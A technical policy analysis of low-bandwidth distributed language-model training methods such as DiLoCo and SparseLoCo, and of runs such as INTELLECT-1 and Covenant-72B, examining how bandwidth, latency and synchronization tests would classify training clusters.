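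Five steps in the running example last 25 seconds, far longer than a signal takes to reach any point on Earth, so latency hardly restricts this kind of training.

Finally, the sites send each value in the outer gradient in 4 bits instead of 16. One bit is for the sign and three are for the exponent, so each value is plus or minus a power of two. The receiving site adds the values up at 32-bit precision. With two sites, each can send its whole 4-bit outer gradient to the other, which takes 400 gigabits per round and reduces the average bandwidth from 3.2 to 0.8 Gbit/s.

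Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from the 4-bit format. Setting some of the values to zero worked clearly worse in their tests, although other sparse methods compress much further. Rounding stops working well not far below 4 bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a 2026 test on a 2-billion-parameter model in which the loss rose by 0.09% at 4 bits, 32% at 2 bits and 83% at 1 bit.

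The simulations for 100 billion parameters use almost the same inputs as the running example, with 4.9 seconds of computation per step and H = 100. They give the link capacity, in Gbit/s, that keeps the accelerators computing for a given share of the time:

| Method | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous data parallelism | 184.2 | 390.7 | 390.7 | 471.5 |
| DiLoCo | 3.0 | 23.3 | 49.4 | 184.2 |
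| With fragments | 2.4 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 19.3 |
| With fragments and overlap | 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit values | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The synchronous figure for 95% is higher than the same paper's rounded figure of 300 Gbit/s. The DiLoCo figures are close to the simple formula's results up to 95% and lower at 99%, presumably because the simulation overlaps some of the transfer with computation. The simulation leaves out the networks inside each site, so real systems would need somewhat more bandwidth.

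Fragments make the most difference for a developer who wants almost no waiting, reducing the requirement at 99% from 184 to 19 Gbit/s. With overlap as well, the requirement hardly depends on how much waiting the developer accepts. Joint training is still possible over a link slower than the average traffic, but at half the average rate the run takes about twice as long.

### What local training costs in model quality

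Low traffic matters little to regulators if the resulting models are poor. The 2023 experiments used small models, with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight workers continued training a 150-million-parameter model for 128 rounds of 500 steps. Their machines had 16 A100 GPUs each and were not all in the same region. The results are given as perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

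| Method | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Synchronous training with eight times the batch | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat synchronous training with the same amount of computation while communicating 500 times less. That comparison may overstate DiLoCo's advantage, because the researchers tuned its outer settings but left the inner ones unchanged, and a batch eight times larger often needs different settings. The last row shows that using the same amount of computation for a longer synchronous run produced a better model, so DiLoCo saved time but used computation less efficiently.

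Increasing the number of workers from 8 to 64 took eight times the computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

Streaming DiLoCo still nearly matched synchronous training on larger models. With two replicas, H = 100 and 4-bit values, it reached a loss of 2.50 on a model of 1 billion parameters, compared with 2.49 for synchronous training. At 4 billion parameters, it reached 2.26, compared with 2.25. Douillard and colleagues also trained the smaller model on 250 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount for its size, and both methods reached 2.45. The synchronous run exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while the streaming run exchanged 11. Over a link of 1 Gbit/s, the synchronous run would have taken an estimated 1,097 hours and the streaming run less than nine. Using four replicas halved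 the number of steps but gave a slightly higher loss of 2.47.

The most careful comparison is the 2025 scaling-law study, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, it tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each method and each number of replicas. It used fitted curves to choose the settings for 4 and 10 billion. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and H was 30. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to synchronous training:

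| Parameters | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in computation. On the study's fitted curve for synchronous training, reducing loss by 1% requires a model about 11% larger, trained on 11% more text, and so about 23% more computation. By this rough conversion, a synchronous run could match eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters with about a fifth less computation, and four replicas at 10 billion with about 6% less. A developer with one large site would probably not accept wasting a fifth of its computation, but one whose accelerators are already in several places might.

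The penalty clearly shrinks as models grow from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, but the evidence is thinner for larger models. The fitted curves imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should match synchronous training at roughly 4 billion parameters and do slightly better at 10 billion, but in the actual 10-billion run its loss was still 0.3% higher. The curves also miss the 10-billion losses by about 3%, ten times that gap, so they can't show which method would do better at 100 billion.

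DiLoCo performs well partly because of its outer step. With a single replica, which saves no communication, DiLoCo beat ordinary training at every model size. A developer with one site could also use the outer step, so single-replica DiLoCo is the better baseline. Four replicas at 10 billion parameters were about 0.5% behind it, which corresponds to wasting about a tenth of the computation.

The study also varied H from 1 to 300. Except at H = 1, where the outer step does harm, the loss rose gradually with H, and more slowly for larger models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the rise to the replicas drifting further apart, which makes their average movement a poorer substitute for the update that synchronous training would have made. This explanation is close to what Stich's bound would suggest.

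Newer results are more favourable to larger numbers of replicas. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which describes an asynchronous variant that averages differently, reports that eight replicas matched synchronous training on text and vision benchmarks for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Sixteen replicas did slightly worse in a test at 2 billion parameters. Training on more text also helped. At 2 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, eight replicas scored 54.4 on the text benchmarks, against 55.1 for synchronous training, but with 1.3 trillion tokens they scored 64.9, against 64.5. Benchmark averages are noisy, however, and might not show a 1% difference in loss.

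The model in the running example is ten times larger than the largest in any of these comparisons. There is strong evidence that two sites can train a model of several billion parameters together with almost no loss in quality. It is reasonable to expect the same at 100 billion, but these experiments do not establish it.

### What a speed threshold would conclude

The two US thresholds are 300 and 100 Gbit/s, and the draft treaty's is 25 Gbit/s. If they apply to the total capacity of the link between the sites, the simulated capacity for synchronous training at 95% utilization exceeds all three. Original DiLoCo exceeds the 100 and 25 Gbit/s thresholds at 99% utilization, only the 25 Gbit/s threshold at 95%, and none at 90%. Its classification therefore depends on how much idle time the developer will accept, even though the sites train the same model in the same way in each case. Streaming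 DiLoCo stays below 25 Gbit/s at all of these utilization levels.

Changing the other inputs moves the average traffic just as easily. All the rows below assume two sites:

| Parameters | H | Step time | Bits per value | Average Gbit/s per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 5 s | 16 | 320 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 5 s | 16 | 32 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 5 s | 16 | 3.2 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 5 s | 4 | 0.8 |
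| 100 billion | 100 | 1 s | 16 | 16 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 5 s | 16 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 5 s | 16 | 3.2 |

The last row shows fully synchronous training, yet it produces exactly as much traffic as training a model 100 times larger that synchronizes every 100 steps. No fixed bandwidth threshold can separate joint training from separate work, or even tightly coupled training from loosely coupled training.

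A limit on the synchronization interval would have similar problems. Loss rises gradually as the interval H grows, so there is no natural point where training stops being joint. It is also unclear which interval the limit should apply to in Streaming DiLoCo, because the sites synchronize each weight every 100 steps but exchange some data every two or three. The same number of steps can also take seconds or many minutes.

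The table varies one input at a time, but in practice a larger model also makes each step longer. Training an ordinary model takes about six operations per parameter for every token. If a batch has B tokens and all the sites together perform F useful operations per second, a step on a model of N parameters takes 6 × N × B / F seconds. With b bits per value, the gradient takes up N × b bits, and the average traffic per site becomes

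2 × (M − 1)/M × b × F / (6 × B × H) bits per second.

The required bandwidth depends on the speed of the accelerators, the batch size, the synchronization interval, the precision and, slightly, the number of sites, but not on the size of the model. This is why, in the simulations of Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit values, models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters all need between 1 and 2 Gbit/s for 95% utilization.

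Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, since the sites have to synchronize all the parameters but use only some of them for each token. For original DiLoCo with H = 100 and 95% utilization, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* gives a bandwidth requirement of 72 Gbit/s for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses about 5% of them per token. Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token, needs 34 Gbit/s.

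The running example is small by the standards of the US definitions. Under the formula, it corresponds to about 3,000 H100s if the batch is 10 million tokens and the accelerators achieve 40% of their theoretical maximum. The earlier case of two sites with 60,000 H100s each has forty times as many, so synchronous training with the same batch size would need an average of 12,800 Gbit/s. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduces that to 128 Gbit/s, which is still above the SB 1047 threshold, and also using 4-bit values reduces it to 32 Gbit/s.

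The link in that case carried 10 Gbit/s. At H = 100, even with 4-bit values, the accelerators would spend about two-thirds of their time waiting. At H = 500, the average bandwidth needed falls to 6.4 Gbit/s, and the two sites could train one model at nearly full speed. The 2023 tests of that interval used models of at most 400 million parameters, so the loss of quality at this scale is unknown. A larger batch would also reduce the traffic, and DiLoCo tolerated larger batches than synchronous training in the scaling-law study. A low-capacity link is therefore somewhat better evidence that two sites are working separately when the sites are very large than when they are small, but it does not rule out joint training in either case.

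## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: training over the public internet with compressed updates

INTELLECT-1 (2024, 10 billion parameters) and Covenant-72B (2026, 72 billion parameters) are large language models trained on small groups of GPUs in different cities and continents, connected only by the public internet. The links between groups ran at a few gigabits per second at most, far below the 100 and 300 Gbit/s in the US cluster definitions. In both projects, each replica trained alone for many steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo, and also compressed its updates before sending them.

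### Compression and error feedback

Quantization reduces the precision of the numbers in an update. INTELLECT-1's version takes a group of values from the outer gradient and computes their mean and standard deviation, σ. It divides the range from 6σ below the mean to 6σ above it into 256 equal bins. The sender sends only each value's bin number, which takes 8 bits instead of 32, and the receiver fills in the average of the values in that bin. With four bins, each value takes 2 bits.

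Top-k sparsification sends only the k entries with the largest absolute values and treats the rest as zero. Covenant-72B divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the top 64 entries of each. The receiver needs each entry's position in the block, which takes 12 bits, and its value, which takes 2, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. At 32 bits per value, the full block would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. At the 4 bits per value used by Streaming DiLoCo, it would take only 18 times as many, so a compression ratio is hard to interpret without its baseline.

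Sparsification alone would lose most of what a replica learned, because every replica restarts from the shared weights after an exchange. Error feedback prevents this by keeping the unsent remainder in a buffer and adding it to the next update:

buffer ← β × buffer + new outer gradient

message ← the k largest entries of the buffer, quantized

buffer ← buffer − message

Suppose a model has three weights, a replica may send one entry per round, and its outer gradient is (0.10, 0.04, 0.03) every time. With β = 1 and no quantization, five rounds look like this:

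| Round | Buffer before sending | Sent | Left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.04, 0.03 | First entry, 0.10 | 0, 0.04, 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 | First entry, 0.10 | 0, 0.08, 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.09 | Second entry, 0.12 | 0.10, 0, 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.04, 0.12 | First entry, 0.20 | 0, 0.04, 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.15 | Third entry, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.08, 0 |

Without error feedback, the replica would send the first entry five times and the other two weights would never change. With error feedback, it has sent (0.40, 0.12, 0.15) and still holds (0.10, 0.08, 0), which add up to the full five rounds of movement. Small, steady changes are therefore sent eventually, though late. Covenant-72B used β = 0.95, so an unsent remainder shrinks by 5% per round.

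The buffer also keeps what quantization rounds off. This is probably why 2-bit values work with error feedback, although 2-bit rounding did serious harm in the earlier test of Decoupled DiLoCo.

### SparseLoCo and DeMo

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which combines this kind of compression with local steps. Each replica takes H steps with AdamW, adds its outer gradient to its buffer and sends the largest entries as 2-bit values. Every replica then collects all the messages, averages them and subtracts the average from the shared weights.

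SparseLoCo drops DiLoCo's outer momentum, the running sum of past updates. Adding top-k sparsification to ordinary DiLoCo gave poor results, even with error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the momentum kept repeating the few large entries that were sent. The error-feedback buffer already carries past updates forward, so it can replace the momentum. In a model of 512 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with outer momentum and 2.87 without it. When each replica kept its own momentum and deleted the momentum's largest entries after every exchange, much as error feedback does, the loss was again 2.76.

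The same paper compares several methods on a model of that size, with eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. The total below is the message size times the number of exchanges:

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
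| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3% of entries | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo sent about 900 times less data than synchronous training and reached almost the same loss. Its loss was also close on a small mixture-of-experts model, a type that needs unusually high bandwidth relative to its computation, at 2.741 compared with 2.739 for synchronous training.

But the savings from long intervals and from sparsification don't simply multiply. At H = 100, SparseLoCo had to send about an eighth of the entries to beat DiLoCo, with a loss of 2.85. After more local steps, more of the weights have changed enough to be worth sending.

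DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization), described by Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), compresses updates but has no local steps. At every training step, each replica adds its gradient to its own momentum. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites each block of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, and sends only the largest coefficients. It then subtracts what it sent from the momentum, so the momentum also serves as the error-feedback buffer. On a 1-billion-parameter model, one setting reduced the data per step from 2,417 to 55 MB and scored slightly better than synchronous AdamW on three simple benchmarks. The comparison by Sarfi and colleagues, shown in the table, is less favourable to DeMo.

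A reduction the size of DeMo's would cut the average traffic in the running example of two sites and 100 billion parameters from 320 Gbit/s to about 7 Gbit/s. The sites would then count as separate under every speed threshold discussed so far, but as tightly coupled as possible under a test based on synchronization frequency.

### OpenDiLoCo's measurement of the cost

Before INTELLECT-1, the US company Prime Intellect reproduced DiLoCo in a smaller run. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes training a model of 1.1 billion parameters on four machines with eight H100s each, in Canada, Finland and two US states. The links between them ran at 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The machines trained independently for about 67 minutes, then exchanged updates for 5 minutes, so communication took 6.9% of the time.

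The paper also measured how much local training reduced quality, by comparing four DiLoCo replicas with a synchronous run on the same amount of data. Synchronous training reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the replicas synchronized every 125 steps and 11.14 when they synchronized every 500, the interval used between continents. Judging roughly from the training curves, the 125-step run needed about 20% more computation to match the synchronous one. A conference abstract of *OpenDiLoCo* concludes that DiLoCo is not necessarily a replacement for synchronous training, because it uses computation less efficiently in shorter runs.

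### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect then scaled the method up about tenfold. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) says 30 independent contributors supplied machines with eight H100s each. The run began with 4 machines and grew to as many as 14, or 112 H100s, in up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. It processed 1 trillion tokens in 42 days.

The links between machines ran at 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s. Each machine took 100 local steps, which lasted about 38 minutes, and then exchanged an 8-bit outer gradient with the others. The time for an exchange depended mostly on geography:

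| Machines located in | Median exchange time | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 minutes | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 85.6% |
| Three continents | 7.8 minutes | 83.0% |

Machines joined and left during the run, mostly without trouble. When 4 of 12 dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

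INTELLECT-1 was respectable for its size but not strong. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns about 25%. Meta's first LLaMA models, also trained on about 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1 trailed both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that was trained with a similar amount of computation.

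The case for INTELLECT-1 is weakest on efficiency. The 83% to 96% in the report is the share of time the GPUs spent computing, which doesn't measure how much the model learned from it. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same data in a single cluster, and Prime Intellect did not report such a run. If OpenDiLoCo's 20% penalty also applied here, the global configuration would have made about 69% as much progress as the same GPUs in one building. The real figure could be higher or lower, since INTELLECT-1 was a larger model but was trained with more replicas.

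### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, count at least 70 different participants, or peers, over the run. They coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors. Software called Gauntlet tested a sample of the updates in each round by checking whether they lowered the loss, and selected which ones to use. The two runs compare as follows:

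| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Replicas at once | Up to 14 | Up to 20, average 16.9 |
| Accelerators per replica | 8 H100s | At least 8 B200s |
| Local steps per round | 100 | 30 |
| Compression of each update, relative to 32-bit values | 4 times | 146 times |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
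| Exchange time per round | 1.7 to 7.8 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time computing | 83% to 96% | 94.5% |

The 94.5% doesn't account for discarded work. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9, so about 30% of the submissions went unused. Some of those may have been copied or faulty.

The paper's link speeds, at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, are hard to reconcile with its other figures. One compressed update for 72 billion parameters takes up about 2 GB, so with 20 peers, each must download 37 GB of updates from the other 19. That takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, but 75 seconds at 500 mega*bytes* per second (4 Gbit/s), which is close to the reported 70 seconds. The stated units may therefore be wrong. If the links were limited to 500 Mbit/s, the GPUs would have computed only about two-thirds of the time.

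Lidin and colleagues compare the finished model with two models of similar size from conventional clusters:

| Benchmark (% correct) | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
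| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2 and slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. This is a good result for a model trained over the internet. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU may come partly from the last 14 billion tokens of training, a selected mixture that included instruction-following examples. It scored 61.1%, below both other models, in an evaluation by Sarfi and colleagues that lists it at 1 trillion tokens. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored higher than K2's chat version on competition mathematics (26% against 19%) but lower on school arithmetic problems (64% against 79%).

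Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in training data, recipe and amount of text. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. In issue 449 of his newsletter *ImportAI*, Clark (2026) writes that people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is perhaps slightly old-fashioned by 2026.

The small SparseLoCo experiments suggest that the method noticeably reduces model quality. With 16 replicas, 512 million parameters and the same share of entries sent as in Covenant-72B, the loss was 3% above synchronous training at H = 15 and 9% above it at H = 50. Covenant-72B used an interval between these, H = 30. The gap may shrink in larger models, as it did for DiLoCo, but measuring it at 72 billion parameters would take a second run of the same size.

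### Larger models since

Other projects have trained larger models over slow links, though apparently none has completed a run with more computation. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a 2026 run with 100 billion parameters that stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of cost. The run used about 1/700 as much computation as Covenant-72B. 0G, a decentralized AI infrastructure company, points to DiLoCoX, which reached 107 billion parameters in 2025, but calls it a training framework and Covenant-72B a finished model. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported a plan for a far larger run on the network that trained Covenant-72B.

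Orion-100B split each replica into 16 consecutive groups of layers and put each group on a single A100 GPU, using 48 GPUs in five US data centres. Compression reduced the activations passed between neighbouring GPUs from 141 MB to 2.2 MB. The median upload speed was 856 Mbit/s. No GPU could train anything without the 15 others in its replica, yet a 25 Gbit/s threshold would treat GPUs in different data centres as separate.

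### How the tests would classify the two runs

The internet links in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would not make any of the machines part of the same cluster under the US definitions, or under the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s test taken alone. The definitions could still group some of the machines for other reasons. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 machines in at most eight data centres, so some probably shared a building and perhaps a fast network. A machine in such a building could count as one cluster with an unrelated customer's machine nearby, but not with a machine in Europe that was training the same model.

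In Covenant-72B, each peer uploaded its update to a commercial cloud storage service, and the other peers downloaded it from there. The peers had no direct link to measure, so a rule based on link capacity would have to specify whether a route through a third party counts.

Even a perfect coupling criterion would not have made either run reportable under the US thresholds. Covenant-72B's 20 peers, with eight B200s each, had the combined computing capacity of about 360 H100s, and the threshold is roughly 101,000. The criterion matters more in proposals with low limits, such as one international agreement that would begin regulation at 16 H100s. Each INTELLECT-1 machine had eight H100s and would fall below that limit alone, but the run's 112 H100s together are seven times the limit. A single Covenant-72B peer, equal to about 18 H100s, exceeds it on its own.

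Another possible test is the number of bytes a replica sends per unit of computation. In each round of INTELLECT-1 at its largest, each machine sent about 19 GB and performed roughly 8 × 10^18 operations. The table applies the same calculation to other cases, assuming 16-bit gradients wherever training is synchronous. The running example has a batch of 10 million tokens.

| Case | GB sent per 10^18 operations | GB received per 10^18 operations |
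|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Covenant-72B | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| INTELLECT-1 if synchronous | 480 | 480 |
| Covenant-72B if synchronous | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Running example, synchronous | 67 | 67 |
| Running example, H = 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

This measure has an advantage over link speed because it doesn't change with chip speed. A limit of 20 GB would separate every synchronous case in the table from the others. But it would classify the replicas in both internet runs as doing separate work, although each run was training one model. It would also miss DeMo, which sends little data even though it synchronizes at every step.

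A lower limit of 1 GB would identify INTELLECT-1 as joint training. Covenant-72B would pass or fail depending on whether the rule counted data sent or received, since each peer uploads one update and downloads 19. The running example at H = 100 would still count as two separate sites. With an efficient all-reduce, the number of bytes per operation is

2 × (M − 1) × bytes per value / (6 × B × H),

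where M is the number of replicas and B is the number of tokens in a batch. At the same batch size and interval, 20 small sites therefore score 19 times as high as two large ones. Regulators worried about the largest training runs would probably want the reverse.

A test based on the job would identify both runs as joint training, since every replica began each round from the same weights and the accepted updates changed those weights for all replicas. The test would still have to handle changes in membership. If Gauntlet rejected a Covenant-72B peer's update, that peer had trained its copy of the model for 20 minutes without affecting the shared weights. Whether its GPUs belonged to the cluster in that round is a matter of definition.

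### The distance to frontier training

Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23, which is 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold in the US texts. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training, contrasts INTELLECT-1 with Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used 16,000 H100s, over 140 times as many as INTELLECT-1. In December 2025, Epoch AI counted about 300,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) in the largest data centres, about 800 times the capacity used to train Covenant-72B.

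The gap might narrow. Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will gather enough hardware this decade, and considers bandwidth the smaller obstacle.

Adding more peers would also cause problems. Epoch AI calculates from the DiLoCo results that going from one replica to eight wastes about a third of the computation. Extending that trend to 10,000 replicas, it estimates that training would take six times as much computation for the same result, though this is a long extrapolation. In SparseLoCo, every peer also downloads every other peer's update. With more than about 70 peers, each would receive more data than in an 8-bit all-reduce of the kind INTELLECT-1 used,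 unless the developers changed how they combine the updates.

A frontier developer would more likely connect a few very large sites, and for such a developer the compression matters more than the use of the public internet. In the earlier case of two sites with 60,000 H100s each, synchronous training required an average of 12,800 Gbit/s. With Covenant-72B's compression and its interval of 30 steps, the average falls to about 6 Gbit/s, which that case's 10 Gbit/s link could carry. It is unknown whether the resulting model would be any good, because the replicas in both internet runs typically had eight GPUs, not 60,000.

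## Training one model across distant data centres, with and without lockstep

The largest AI developers already train single models in more than one data centre. If the fibre between sites has enough capacity, the copies of the model can stay in lockstep, combining their gradients at every step as they would in one building. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, lets each site train at its own pace, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. Bandwidth thresholds for deciding which accelerators are training together work well for lockstep training between large sites but fail for Decoupled DiLoCo. A regulator could use latency or the frequency of synchronization instead, but both have serious problems.

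### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, on several clusters. In a transcript in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explains that no single cluster had enough compute and that the company "had to go to multicluster training". It is unclear whether the clusters trained in lockstep. Kryś and colleagues also list Google's Gemini 1.5 as a model trained in several data centres, and note that the distances are not public for either model. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on one campus. It also mentions a test in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

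Microsoft has built a network for training one model across distant data centres. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, and dedicated fibre connects them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* puts the whole fibre network at 120,000 miles, some of it new and some repurposed. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) presents the network as a way to spread many kinds of work across sites, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic data, and reports no finished training run that spanned two sites. The fibre alone doesn't show whether Wisconsin and Atlanta are working on the same model on a given day.

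Training a large model synchronously between cities would exceed all the bandwidth thresholds. In NVIDIA's test, the gradient would be 680 GB at 2 bytes per number. Even at a slow 10 seconds per step, each site would have to send 544 Gbit/s. The two sites would probably count as one cluster under SB 1047 and the Commerce proposal, but would have counted as two under Executive Order 14110, which required a cluster to be in a single data centre.

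### Epoch AI's run across 23 sites

Epoch AI designed its hypothetical run to find out whether a shortage of electricity in any one place would hold back AI training. The run needs 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest US power plant. The design therefore places data centres near 23 gas plants, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a 4,800 km fibre ring. The data centres hold about 3.7 million GPUs in total.

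The length of a training step depends on the batch size. Beyond the critical batch size, adding more text to a step hardly improves the gradient. Extrapolating from published results, Epoch AI estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. At that batch size, the run takes 1.8 million steps, which allows about 4.8 seconds per step if it is to finish in 100 days. If synchronization can add no more than 5% to the time for each step, the sites have about a quarter of a second to exchange gradients.

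Lockstep over long distances is practical only if steps last long enough, so the extrapolation to larger batches matters a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the same GPUs would finish a step in about 0.28 seconds, and the planned 220-millisecond exchange would add 80% to the training time. More fibre would shorten the transfer, but the 24 milliseconds of latency would remain and add about 9%.

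The network's fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of GPUs. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place.

The links in this design have 20,000 times the capacity of the Commerce threshold, so all 23 sites would count as one cluster under a bandwidth test, but they would have counted as 23 under the executive order's definition. The difference would hardly matter for a reporting duty, because even the smallest site could perform about 2.8 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, well above the reporting threshold of 10^20. It would matter for a ban on clusters above, say, 10^21 operations per second, because each site would be allowed by itself, although together they exceed the limit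 about ninefold.

### What a latency limit can identify

Microsoft built the Atlanta data centre on two storeys to shorten the cables between racks, because many AI workloads are very sensitive to latency. But latency matters mostly for exchanges within a layer of the model, so it is a weaker basis for a coupling criterion than the building's design might suggest.

At 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, 1,000 km costs 5 milliseconds each way, and combining gradients between two sites takes two trips. The table compares the delay for two trips with a 5-second training step, and with the 1.5 milliseconds of computation between tensor-parallel exchanges in the eight-GPU example by Avesani and colleagues:

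| Fibre between the sites | Delay for two trips | As a share of a 5-second step | As a share of 1.5 ms within a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.01 ms | 0.0002% | 0.7% |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.02% | 67% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.2% | 670% |
| 20,000 km | 200 ms | 4% | 13,000% |

At the distance in the last row, half the Earth's circumference, latency would slow synchronous data parallelism by only 4%. Tensor parallelism would be impractical even over 1,000 km, because each GPU would compute for 1.5 milliseconds and then wait for 10. In the forward pass, it would be busy 13% of the time, even ignoring the time needed to transfer the data. Faster chips would spend an even smaller share of their time computing.

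Expert parallelism has the same difficulty because tokens travel to their experts and back within a layer. Pipeline parallelism is much less affected by the delay. Splitting the model between two layers adds one trip forward and one trip back for each micro-batch, and the GPUs can process other micro-batches in the meantime. Most of the delay therefore adds to the length of each step only once, while the pipeline fills and empties.

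A limit of 0.1 milliseconds each way, or 20 km of fibre, would group sites that could plausibly split individual layers between them. It would miss synchronous data parallelism between cities, pipelines between cities and every local-update method. It would also group unrelated tenants of the same building. In practice the limit tests for co-location by latency, so nobody has to decide whether a campus is one data centre or several.

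Latency is more useful as evidence about how two sites could be training together. If the sites are 1,000 km apart, an inspector can practically rule out tensor parallelism between them, so each site must hold at least some whole layers of any model they share. A measured round trip of 0.1 milliseconds also proves that two machines are within 10 km of each other, because a signal in ordinary fibre can't travel farther than that and back in that time.

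### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Lockstep becomes more fragile as runs grow, because every replica waits for the slowest and one failed chip can stop them all. In *GPT 4.5*, Tootoonchian says OpenAI would need fault tolerance for the next tenfold increase in scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* mainly addresses this problem, and its low bandwidth use comes from Streaming DiLoCo.

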